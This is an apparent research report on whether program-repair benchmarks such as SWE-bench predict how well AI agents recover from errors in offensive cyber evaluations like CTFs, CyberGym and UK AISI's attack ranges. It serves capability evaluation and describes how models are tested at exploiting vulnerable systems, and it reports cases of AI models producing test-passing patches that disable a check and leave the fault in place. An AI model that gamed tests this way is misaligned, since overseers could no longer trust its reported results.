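# Do automatic program repair benchmarks predict how well AI agents recover from errors in offensive cyber operations?

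## What repair benchmarks and hacking evaluations measure

Automatic program repair software generates fixes for bugs without a programmer writing them. Researchers compare these programs on repair benchmarks, which are sets of known bugs, and score each proposed fix, usually by running tests. Large language models now do much of this repair work, and evaluators also test whether the same models can break into deliberately vulnerable computer systems. Break-ins seldom work at the first attempt, so a model that succeeds has usually had to recover from something that went wrong. Repair also involves correcting something that went wrong, so a high repair score might indicate good recovery, but this depends on what the two kinds of test measure.

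### Finding and fixing bugs

*How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (2018) describes the standard repair task. The system receives a faulty program and its test suite, a set of small checks that the program behaves as it should. Some of the tests pass, and these specify behavior the program must keep. At least one fails, which exposes the bug. The system must return a patch (a set of changes to the code) that makes every test pass.

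Most repair systems work in three steps, which Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, list as fault localization, patch generation and validation. To locate a fault, classical tools count how often each line of code runs in failing and passing tests, and rank highest the lines that run whenever a test fails but rarely when one passes. To generate patches, GenProg, an early system, used a process modelled on evolution. Later systems such as SemFix used logical constraints to work out what the repaired code would have to do, while a language model writes the change directly. To validate a patch, the system compiles the patched program and runs the tests. If a test fails, the system can discard the patch and try again.

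Much of the difficulty in program repair is finding the fault. Sepidband and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 500 real software problems in 61 configurations that varied how much it was told about the fault's location. Giving it the relevant files made its success rate 15 to 17 times as high as giving it none. A repair score therefore depends heavily on whether the model was told where to look, and an agent on an unfamiliar network has to find its own mistakes without that help.

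Passing the tests is also limited evidence that a patch is correct, because a test suite covers only part of what a program should do. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists patches that suppress a symptom without fixing the fault among the standing risks. Meta measured this problem with AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 security flaws found by fuzzing (feeding a program random input until it crashes). In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, models produced a patch that stopped the crash about 60% of the time. Only 5 to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also passed further fuzzing and a comparison with the human programmer's fix.

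Older repair benchmarks such as QuixBugs, BugsInPy and Defects4J contain individual bugs with tests that expose them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, moved the task to whole software projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, that changed the tests and that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 problems.

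For each problem, the model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch. The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changed about 33. The patch succeeds if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still do, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved. Some issues ask for a new feature, so the benchmark does not purely test repair.

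The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI later had engineers check 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that set had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models had seen some of the fixes in training and many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests.

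SWE-bench scores don't measure how well a model recovers from errors, because the evaluator looks only at the final patch. A model that writes that patch on its first try gets the same mark as one that discards nine bad patches first. The model never sees the tests that decide its result. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 repair systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and warn that results reported under the same benchmark name can involve different subsets of problems, different numbers of attempts and different assumptions about who locates the fault.

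### Agents, flags and simulated networks

Hacking evaluations usually test an agent, which is a language model that repeatedly issues commands and reads the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. A trace is the full record of the agent's actions and the responses it received in one run.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each turn of the agent's loop into three steps. First, the agent uses its memory to write a response that contains a command. The scaffold then executes the command, which may change the environment, and returns an observation, such as a program's printed output. Finally, the agent's memory is updated with the response and the observation. In this design, the memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, so by the fifth turn it no longer included a mistake from the first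 unless the agent had carried a note of it forward. This limit comes from the scaffold rather than the model, but it bears directly on the agent's ability to recover from errors.

The most common exercise for such agents is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. *NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, describes two forms of human competition. In attack-defence contests, teams defend their own systems while attacking those of others. In the "Jeopardy" form, teams solve separate challenges without an opponent attacking them. Three widely used benchmarks for models draw on these standalone challenges. The oldest is InterCode-CTF, from *InterCode* by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023). *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes its source as high-school level and excludes some tasks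 as unsolvable.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where they come from | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a practice platform | High-school level |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | New York University's CSAW competitions, 2017–2023 | 1 to 500 points, set by the challenge writers |
| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions, 2022–2024 | Professional level; the fastest human team needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours |

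All three score a task by whether the agent gets the flag. Cybench also has an optional mode with subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps that earn partial credit. These questions also guide the agent, so this mode removes some of the mistakes it might have had to recover from. Every Cybench task comes with a working solution, so an agent is never right to conclude that there is no way in.

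The tasks run in containers, which are isolated software environments that an evaluator can delete and recreate in moments. Yang and colleagues chose containers for InterCode-CTF because some actions an agent might need could permanently damage a real machine. Containers make a CTF resettable, meaning it can return to its starting state after a failed attempt. A company's live network is stateful, meaning it keeps the effects of earlier actions. An intruder who locks an account or sets off an alarm there can't undo the mistake by starting again.

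Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many dependent steps, come closer to that situation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built several after first using CTFs. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it never used the graded questions and answers that many evaluations still relied on in 2023. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and scores each run by the number of steps completed. The newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

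Both CTFs and ranges are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm if someone misused it or left it unchecked. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do the harm. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, which covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and making good decisions once inside a network. The ability to "sensibly adapt its plans in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries" is listed under long-horizon planning, so an evaluator could cover the cyber entry fairly thoroughly without measuring adaptation separately.

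Repair benchmarks are already part of this kind of risk assessment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities, where it helps measure how far models can act on their own.

### Fixing code and correcting course

Fixing another person's code, fixing one's own code and correcting one's own course of action differ in who made the error, what reveals it and whether the fixer has access to what needs fixing.

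Repair benchmarks measure how well a model fixes existing bugs in someone else's code. A bug report describes the fault, and the model can read and edit the codebase. A working patch is known to exist because a programmer has already written one.

In self-repair, also called self-debugging, a model corrects code it has just written after seeing an error or a failed test. In one InterCode experiment, Yang and colleagues let GPT-4 see the results of its database queries and try up to ten times. Its success rate rose from 9.1% on a single try to 73.7%. The loop stopped as soon as the answer was right, though, so the model never had to judge whether it had finished.

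Recovering from errors is harder for an agent inside a system it does not control. The fault is in a plan or an assumption, so there is no file to correct. The agent often cannot read the target's code, and it has no test suite for its own strategy. When a command returns nothing, the cause may be a typing error, a defence that blocked the command, or a wrong assumption about the type of machine being targeted.

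Program repair and hacking overlap when agents write small programs during an attack and have to fix the ones that crash. This overlap is probably the best reason to expect repair skill to carry over to hacking. However, it covers only errors in the agent's own code, and determining their share of all errors requires traces of the agents' runs.

### Error recovery

Error recovery means reaching the goal after an action, an approach or a belief has proved wrong during the same run. It is one kind of runtime adaptation, which is any change of plan during a run in response to the environment. For example, an agent that finds a shortcut by chance and takes it has adapted without having made an error.

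The simplest case is correcting a malformed action. For example, an agent trying to count the lines in a file mistypes the file's name, reads the message that no such file exists, and corrects the spelling. The error message shows what went wrong and more or less how to fix it.

Abandoning a failed approach takes more judgement. Suppose an agent needs the figures from a scanned table and runs a text-extraction tool that returns gibberish. Every command is well formed and no error message appears, so the agent could keep adjusting the tool's settings for the rest of its budget. To recover, it has to abandon the tool and read the image some other way.

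The hardest error to spot is a false belief about the target. Suppose an agent has to correct the opening hours on a museum's practice website. It edits the page, reloads the site and sees the old hours. It edits the page again and nothing changes, because the site runs from a copy on another machine. Typing more carefully or switching editors won't help until the agent drops its assumption about where the page is stored.

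In InterCode, Yang and colleagues found that reducing malformed actions did not always raise success rates. They tested GPT-3.5 with a plain instruction to keep trying, and again with ReAct, a method in which the model reasons in writing before each action. On database tasks, ReAct cut malformed actions from 46.4% to 6.9% and raised success from 47.3% to 58.7%. On command-line tasks, it cut malformed actions from 24.9% to 20.4%, but success fell from 46.5% to 20.5%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the model decided for itself when it was done under ReAct. The traces also showed models in late turns repeating earlier actions and failing to notice that their approach was futile. These models date from 2023, and the rates will have changed a great deal since. Even for newer models, though, the rate of malformed actions measures whether commands are well formed, not whether the approach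 is sound.

Finishing the task does not prove recovery either. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) took 129 real mistakes that agents had made in tasks outside hacking, such as customer service, restored the situation just after each one, and had 12 models continue from there. On tasks in personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. A complete recovery required correcting the error, finishing the job and telling the customer about the mistake. With guidance on how to make the repair, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 errors in telecom and banking tasks but achieved no complete recovery.

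Many of these errors were silent. For example, switching on roaming for the wrong phone line returns a success message. No action available to the agent could fix 15 of the 129 errors, so failing to correct those 15 is not evidence about the model's skill.

A failed run can be just as misleading. Evaluators need to measure exposure, meaning whether the agent reached the point in the task where it could first use the ability being tested. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes security tasks on which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing what it had obtained earlier in the run, but intermediate checkpoints showed that it had mostly never obtained what it needed to reuse. Similarly, a run provides no evidence about recovery if the agent fails before it meets a real obstacle or finishes without making a mistake.

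### Several attempts are not one recovery

Evaluators of code and of hacking often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. For each problem the evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

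before averaging over all problems. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the top is the number of ways to pick k that all failed.

For example, AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30%. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 35 of them contain only failures, which gives 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased and too low on average for k above 1. Here it gives about 66%.

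The 30% and 71% figures are not recovery rates, because the attempts are independent and nothing that goes wrong in one can inform the next. A model that could not recover from errors could produce exactly these numbers if it succeeded three times in ten. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, without ever seeing an error message. They describe such resampling as approximating the rounds of bug-fixing in ordinary programming. That may be a fair approximation for short functions, where starting over takes little effort, but it does not hold in a stateful environment, where the second attempt starts from whatever state the first one left.

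### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is how well a score on one test forecasts performance on another task. For example, an entrance exam has high predictive validity if students with higher marks tend to do better in their later studies. "Repair scores predict recovery" could mean that agents with higher repair scores also recover better than other agents, that an agent's repair score forecasts how well it will recover, or that training that raises repair scores also improves recovery. Each claim needs different evidence.

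The claim about order is that models rank the same way on repair benchmarks as on error recovery in cyber operations. If three models have repair scores of 50, 60 and 70%, the claim holds whether they recover from 5, 6 and 7% of their errors or from 20, 50 and 90%. The rankings can agree without any special connection between the two skills, because models that are better in general tend to be better at both.

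The claim about level is that a given repair score implies a given level of recovery. Anyone who wanted to set a safety threshold on the repair score and skip the hacking evaluation would need this claim to be true. It is a strong claim, because the relation would have to hold across changes of scaffold, budget and benchmark version. Memorisation is also a problem, since a model that had memorised some of the fixes would score higher on repair without recovering any better.

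The claim that training a model to repair code makes it better at recovering from errors is causal, so even a strong correlation between scores across different models cannot establish it. The direct test is to train one copy of a model on repair, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how well the two recover. The claim could be true even if models rank differently on repair and recovery, because models start with different abilities and differ in many ways besides repair training.

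Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others, so the sections that follow test them separately.

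## Self-repair and memorised fixes in code benchmarks

Whether a repair score predicts anything about recovery depends on what produced the score. A model can score well because it is good at fixing code, but also because it had many attempts, saw the fix during training, or wrote a bad patch that the tests missed.

### Early results on self-repair

Self-repair is the kind of repair closest to error recovery, since the model corrects its own mistake. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, explain it in words, and then revise it using the explanation and any test results. They liken this to rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a mistake by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck. They tested Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarCoder on three tasks: translating C++ into Python, writing short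 Python functions from the MBPP problem set, and turning questions into database queries.

The gains depended heavily on whether the model could see test results. On translation, where ten tests checked each program, GPT-4's success rate rose from 77.3% to 90.4%. Without running the tests, it reached 78.4% at best. On database queries, which came with no tests, GPT-4 went from 73.2% to 73.6% and Codex from 81.3% to 84.1%. Chen and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first answers without tests. Most of the successful repairs were small. On the two Python tasks, 60 to 70% of them started from a program that ran but gave the wrong output and was already very close to a correct one.

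### Repairing or starting again

A model that revises its program gets a second attempt, which helps even if the model has no particular skill at repair. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time, and its revisions of failed programs work 20% of the time. One program plus one revision then succeeds in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of cases, which is 14 points better than one program alone but worse than two fresh programs, which would succeed in 1 − 0.70² = 51% of cases. If a revision takes as much compute as a new program, revising on this problem is better than starting again only when revisions work more than 30% of the time. Across a whole benchmark that threshold is lower, because the problems left to revise are mostly ones on which a fresh attempt would probably fail too.

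*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection that includes interview and competition questions. For each repair strategy, the model without repair got as many fresh attempts as the number of programs the strategy could produce.

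On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten initial programs and one revision of each than with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten revisions of each, it did 3% worse than with 22 fresh ones. Starting from more programs therefore helped more than revising the same program repeatedly. GPT-4's largest gain on APPS was 8% over the baseline. GPT-3.5 gained very little overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems.

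Diagnosis was the weak point in self-repair. Olausson and colleagues took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and asked 16 people to explain the faults. GPT-4's revisions passed 33.3% of the time when it worked from its own explanations and 52.6% when it worked from the human ones. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. People also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The experiment used a complete set of tests to show that a program was wrong, which is more feedback than an intruder gets from a live target.

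### Seven newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model had up to five attempts at every problem in HumanEval and in a 257-problem version of MBPP. After a failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message, and had to return a corrected function. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved at each stage and the percentage of first-attempt failures that the model eventually fixed.

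| Model | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 72.7 |
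| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 63.6 |

The first repair brought the largest gain for every model, and the first two together brought 76 to 95% of the total gain. Total gains were larger on MBPP, at 16 to 30 points.

Success also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, models fixed about 77% of name errors, in which the program refers to something undefined and the error message identifies it. They fixed about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong answer. Assertion errors were the most common failures for all seven models. On one problem that it never solved, Llama 4 Maverick produced a wrong answer, then a name error, two more wrong answers and finally a program that ran out of time.

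Arimbur concludes that self-repair now helps every model, even small ones that earlier work had found it could harm. This result is partly built into the measure, which counted a problem as solved once any attempt passed, so a model's score could not fall. The error messages also came from the same tests that decided the score, whereas a model working on SWE-bench never sees the deciding tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17-point gain, the largest on HumanEval, was partly due to formatting, because its written reasoning sometimes disrupted the software that extracted its code. Gains also depended on the prompt. Over two repair attempts, Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points when the prompt simply asked for a corrected function and 12.2 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

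Arimbur's comparison of repair with five fresh attempts, run on four of the models, is the result most relevant to the 2023 work. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, still did better with fresh attempts (79.9%) than with repair (76.8%). Qwen3 scored 92.7% with both. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair by 2.4 points and Scout by 3.6. These leads are small. The 70B model's lead amounts to four problems, and its first-attempt score varied by 3 points between runs that should have been identical. The fresh attempts also used a more random sampling setting than the repairs.

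Repair used 11 to 54% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than fresh attempts in this comparison. Much of that saving probably comes from the repair loop ending as soon as a program passed. By Arimbur's counts, the 70B model wrote 236 programs in the loop. Five fresh attempts at each of the 164 problems would produce 820.

So the 2023 conclusion is now too strong for mid-sized models, which do at least as well on easy problems by repairing their code as by starting again. The finding about diagnosis has held up better, since the errors that models still struggle to fix are those with the least informative messages.

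Across the seven models in the table, the rank correlation between first-attempt score and the percentage of failures fixed is exactly zero. Qwen3 ranks first on one measure and sixth on the other. This is weak evidence, because each percentage is based on only 20 to 54 failures and a model that seldom fails is left with harder problems. Still, writing code and repairing it are much more similar to each other than either is to hacking, and first-attempt scores did not predict repair rates here.

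### How much of a repair score is recall

Bugs in public benchmarks have public fixes, which are likely to end up in training data. *BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much this matters by altering familiar bugs. It used 217 Java bugs from Defects4J and ran two repair tools, ChatRepair and CigaR, each with GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2. Both tools revise their patches after seeing compiler and test output.

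The six combinations produced a passing patch for 53.92 to 81.57% of the original bugs. Ma and colleagues then renamed functions and variables, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The best result fell to 43.32% according to their abstract, although their introduction gives a range of 21.66 to 50.69% across two ways of choosing the new names. They also planted similar bugs in other open-source projects, and the tools fixed 13.46 to 41.34% of them.

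For one bug, Compress-7, both tools using GPT-3.5 kept producing the same fix after the renaming, including the old function name, which no longer existed. They did so despite feedback from the compiler and the tests. In this case, memorisation hindered error correction as well as inflating the score.

The overall drop is harder to interpret. Only 6.91 to 23.04% of the original bugs got a fix identical to the human one. Renaming also removes clues that would help a programmer who had never seen the code. The last test was also stricter, because a planted bug generally counted as fixed only if the tool repaired more than one version of it. Roughly 26 to 60% of the planted bugs had at least one version fixed.

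In a better-controlled experiment, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised both SWE-bench Verified problems and newer problems that the models could not have seen. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example), and reordered and rewrote code without changing what it did. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1, fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Success rates on the newer problems did not fall, as they should have if the disguise had simply made the work harder.

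Disguising the projects mainly made it harder for the models to find the relevant code. They spent more than 80% of their extra steps exploring. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a related result by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark's projects and up to 53% for outside files. Familiarity with a project therefore partly substitutes for fault localization, a step that Sepidband and colleagues found to be very important for success.

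Chen and colleagues also tested recall directly, by giving each model a problem's identifier and fragments of the issue but no code. For more than 65% of the problems, every model supplied details that were not in the prompt. For more than 18%, these details included parts of the fix or the tests.

Newer models may memorise less, but the evidence is mixed. *ASAD* (2026) cites work in which Llama 3 and Mistral models behaved similarly on familiar benchmarks and unseen code. It also argues that a model reciting fixes would score far above the 32.5% that its own best system reached on Defects4J. That argument rules out wholesale recall, but the system could still have recalled some fixes. *E2E-SWE* (2026), which has models build whole programs from a specification, suggests that some of the strongest systems do memorise code. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which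 over half of their code overlapped with the original in runs of 12 tokens, while eight other models had no such tasks.

### Patches that pass but leave the fault

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined plausible patches from three leading tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not always a mistake, but they judged 28.6% of a sample of 77 such patches to be certainly wrong. They estimate that weak testing inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

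One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, the program rejected points with real coordinates, with an error message saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human fix corrected the check, but the generated patch turned it off in that mode, which removed the error but also let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates. The generated patch passed the benchmark's tests.

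The problem gets worse when a model writes the tests that guide its own repairs, as it often must when a bug report includes none. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) started with 449 problems for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced both patches and tests. In 220 cases the patch failed the generated test, and the model then had up to 15 rounds to revise either one. The patch then passed in 22 cases, but 14 of those patches failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the remaining eight, one had already been correct, and the revisions broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five problems. GPT-4o did about as badly, with 13 of its 22 passing patches failing the hidden tests.

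This experiment resembles an agent's situation in an attack more than HumanEval does, because the model had to rely on its own idea of success. The loop could show that the patch now passed the test, but not that both rested on the same misunderstanding.

Security patches need stricter checking because they must block the attack and keep the program working. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 230 real vulnerabilities. The best model or agent repaired 53 (23.0%), and most successful repairs involved simple patches. Together, the systems repaired 98 vulnerabilities, but only five were repaired by every system, so two systems with similar totals could have fixed quite different flaws.

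### Where SWE-bench Verified and its successors stand

Before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the full set of 500. Most of these faults made the tests too strict, for example by requiring a function name that the issue never mentioned. Such a test fails a model that reasons well from the issue but can be passed by one that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it recalled the relevant parameter from the project's release notes in its written reasoning.

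OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human oversight found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of cases were unsolvable.

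OpenAI has not named a successor. Other developers still use these benchmarks, but with precautions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench keep adding recent problems, which limits how much models can rely on memorised fixes but means that scores from different months cover different tasks. Public leaderboards also make it hard to compare models. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 13% of the entries for SWE-bench Verified do not state which language model they used.

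These faults matter most when comparing models of similar strength. Disguising the projects lowered one model's score by 6.0 points and another's by 14.4, so recall alone could reverse the order of two models 8 points apart. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in the half-year before OpenAI abandoned it. Neither recall nor weak tests could explain the whole rise from 1.96% in 2023, so the scores do distinguish between models released years apart. However, such models also differ in general ability.

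## Coding models and coding agents tried on hacking tasks

Two studies from 2025 help show whether skill at repair carries over to hacking. They gave hacking tasks to models that developers had trained specifically to fix software, and the models did badly in both studies. Yet general models running inside ordinary coding agents do well at hacking, so it is unclear what exactly failed to carry over.

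### Models trained to fix software

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, each with 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Instruct-32B is a general-purpose model, while SWE-agent-LM-32B had been trained further on software engineering tasks. Both worked in the same scaffold on 323 tasks from the three CTF benchmarks, with one attempt and at most 40 turns per task. The researchers then trained both models on the same simulated records of CTF runs and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after that training.

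| Benchmark | Tasks | SWE-agent-LM, before | Qwen2.5-Instruct, before | SWE-agent-LM, after | Qwen2.5-Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 34.1 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| All tasks | 323 | 12.7 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 27.9 |

Zhuo and colleagues concluded from the scores before CTF training that the skills needed for debugging and code completion "do not transfer to cybersecurity tasks". They argue that hacking requires deeper exploration, an ability to detect vulnerabilities and practice with specialised tools.

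Most of the evidence for this comes from one benchmark. Before the CTF training, SWE-agent-LM solved 41 tasks and Qwen2.5-Instruct solved 75. InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level set, accounts for 31 of the 34-task difference. SWE-agent-LM solved 8 tasks on NYU CTF Bench and 2 on Cybench, while Qwen2.5-Instruct solved 9 and 4. Both models failed nearly all the tasks on these two harder benchmarks, which could hide a real difference in skill, so the results provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

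The gap on InterCode-CTF is too large to be chance. The repair-trained model scored 34.1%, the same as a general Qwen2.5 model with only 7 billion parameters. One likely reason is that its training had damaged other abilities. The smaller SWE-agent-LM, also with 7 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks. The researchers inspected its runs and found that it failed to follow basic instructions. They suspected severe overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted so closely to its training tasks that it did poorly on others. The larger version followed basic instructions, but milder overfitting could still have made it fail many easy tasks.

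The results after the CTF training fit this explanation. The smaller repair-trained model rose from zero to 16.7%, against 16.8% for the general model of the same size, and the larger one came within five tasks of its general counterpart. Models that lacked an ability essential to hacking would probably not have caught up so quickly. But if repair training had taught them something useful that poor instruction-following had masked, they should have scored higher than the general models, and they didn't. The CTF training may also have hidden a small difference in either direction.

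The two models also have different starting points. SWE-agent-LM derives from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the coding version of Qwen2.5, but Zhuo and colleagues compared it with the general version. Part of SWE-agent-LM's deficit may therefore predate its training on software engineering tasks. The comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, whose scores are needed to tell whether repair training helped or harmed the model.

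### Low scores on CyberGym

The other 2025 result comes from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main setting, Level 1, the agent gets a short description of a known flaw and the source code from before the fix. It must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. It can test inputs on the vulnerable version and revise them based on the results. This is only one part of an attack, with no network to cross and no defender, but it does involve repeated failure and revision.

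Three of the eleven models in the study, SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B, were specially trained for SWE-bench. None solved more than 2.0% of the tasks, despite strong results on SWE-bench. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% without extended reasoning. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

The low scores may be due to the three models' size. Each has 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. An unfamiliar scaffold is not a good explanation, because the models' developers had optimised them for OpenHands, the coding scaffold that Wang and colleagues used. The study did not include the models from which the three derive, so it is unknown whether the repair training raised or lowered their scores.

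Scores this low can also result from a model stopping early. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, solved only 37 of the 1,507 tasks (2.5%). Wang and colleagues found that it often ended the run with a request for user confirmation, which none of the other models did. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could have revised a failed input.

These results count most clearly against the claim that repair scores predict a model's level of hacking performance. A strong SWE-bench score did not guarantee even a modest score on CyberGym, so nobody could have used it to estimate how well these models would do at hacking. The results are much weaker evidence on whether repair training improves hacking, because neither study tested the same model with and without that training.

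Neither study measured recovery either, because both counted only solved tasks. Wang and colleagues describe how several models handled one CyberGym task. GPT-4.1 solved it by repeatedly adapting a sample file from the project. SWE-Gym-32B ran into errors because it used the wrong file path. The other two repair-trained models kept generating test files that didn't work, as did Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed the task. The example therefore doesn't show that repair training caused the failures.

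By a broader count, about 30% of GPT-4.1's runs ended early without success because the agent either gave up or wrongly declared that it had finished. Nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs instead failed close to the 100-step limit, often after the agent had tried one input after another.

### General coding agents on web challenges

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code combines a general model with a scaffold built for programming. Testing one on hacking tasks therefore helps show whether an agent must be specially designed to hack well, which is a different question from the one addressed by testing a repair-trained model.

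Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested agents on 30 web challenges covering 14 classes of vulnerability. They built three designs. The first was a single agent, the second added a reviewer that could reject a proposed action before it ran, and the third also added a planner that explored the target first. With GPT-5, each design solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once in three runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19, but in a single run.

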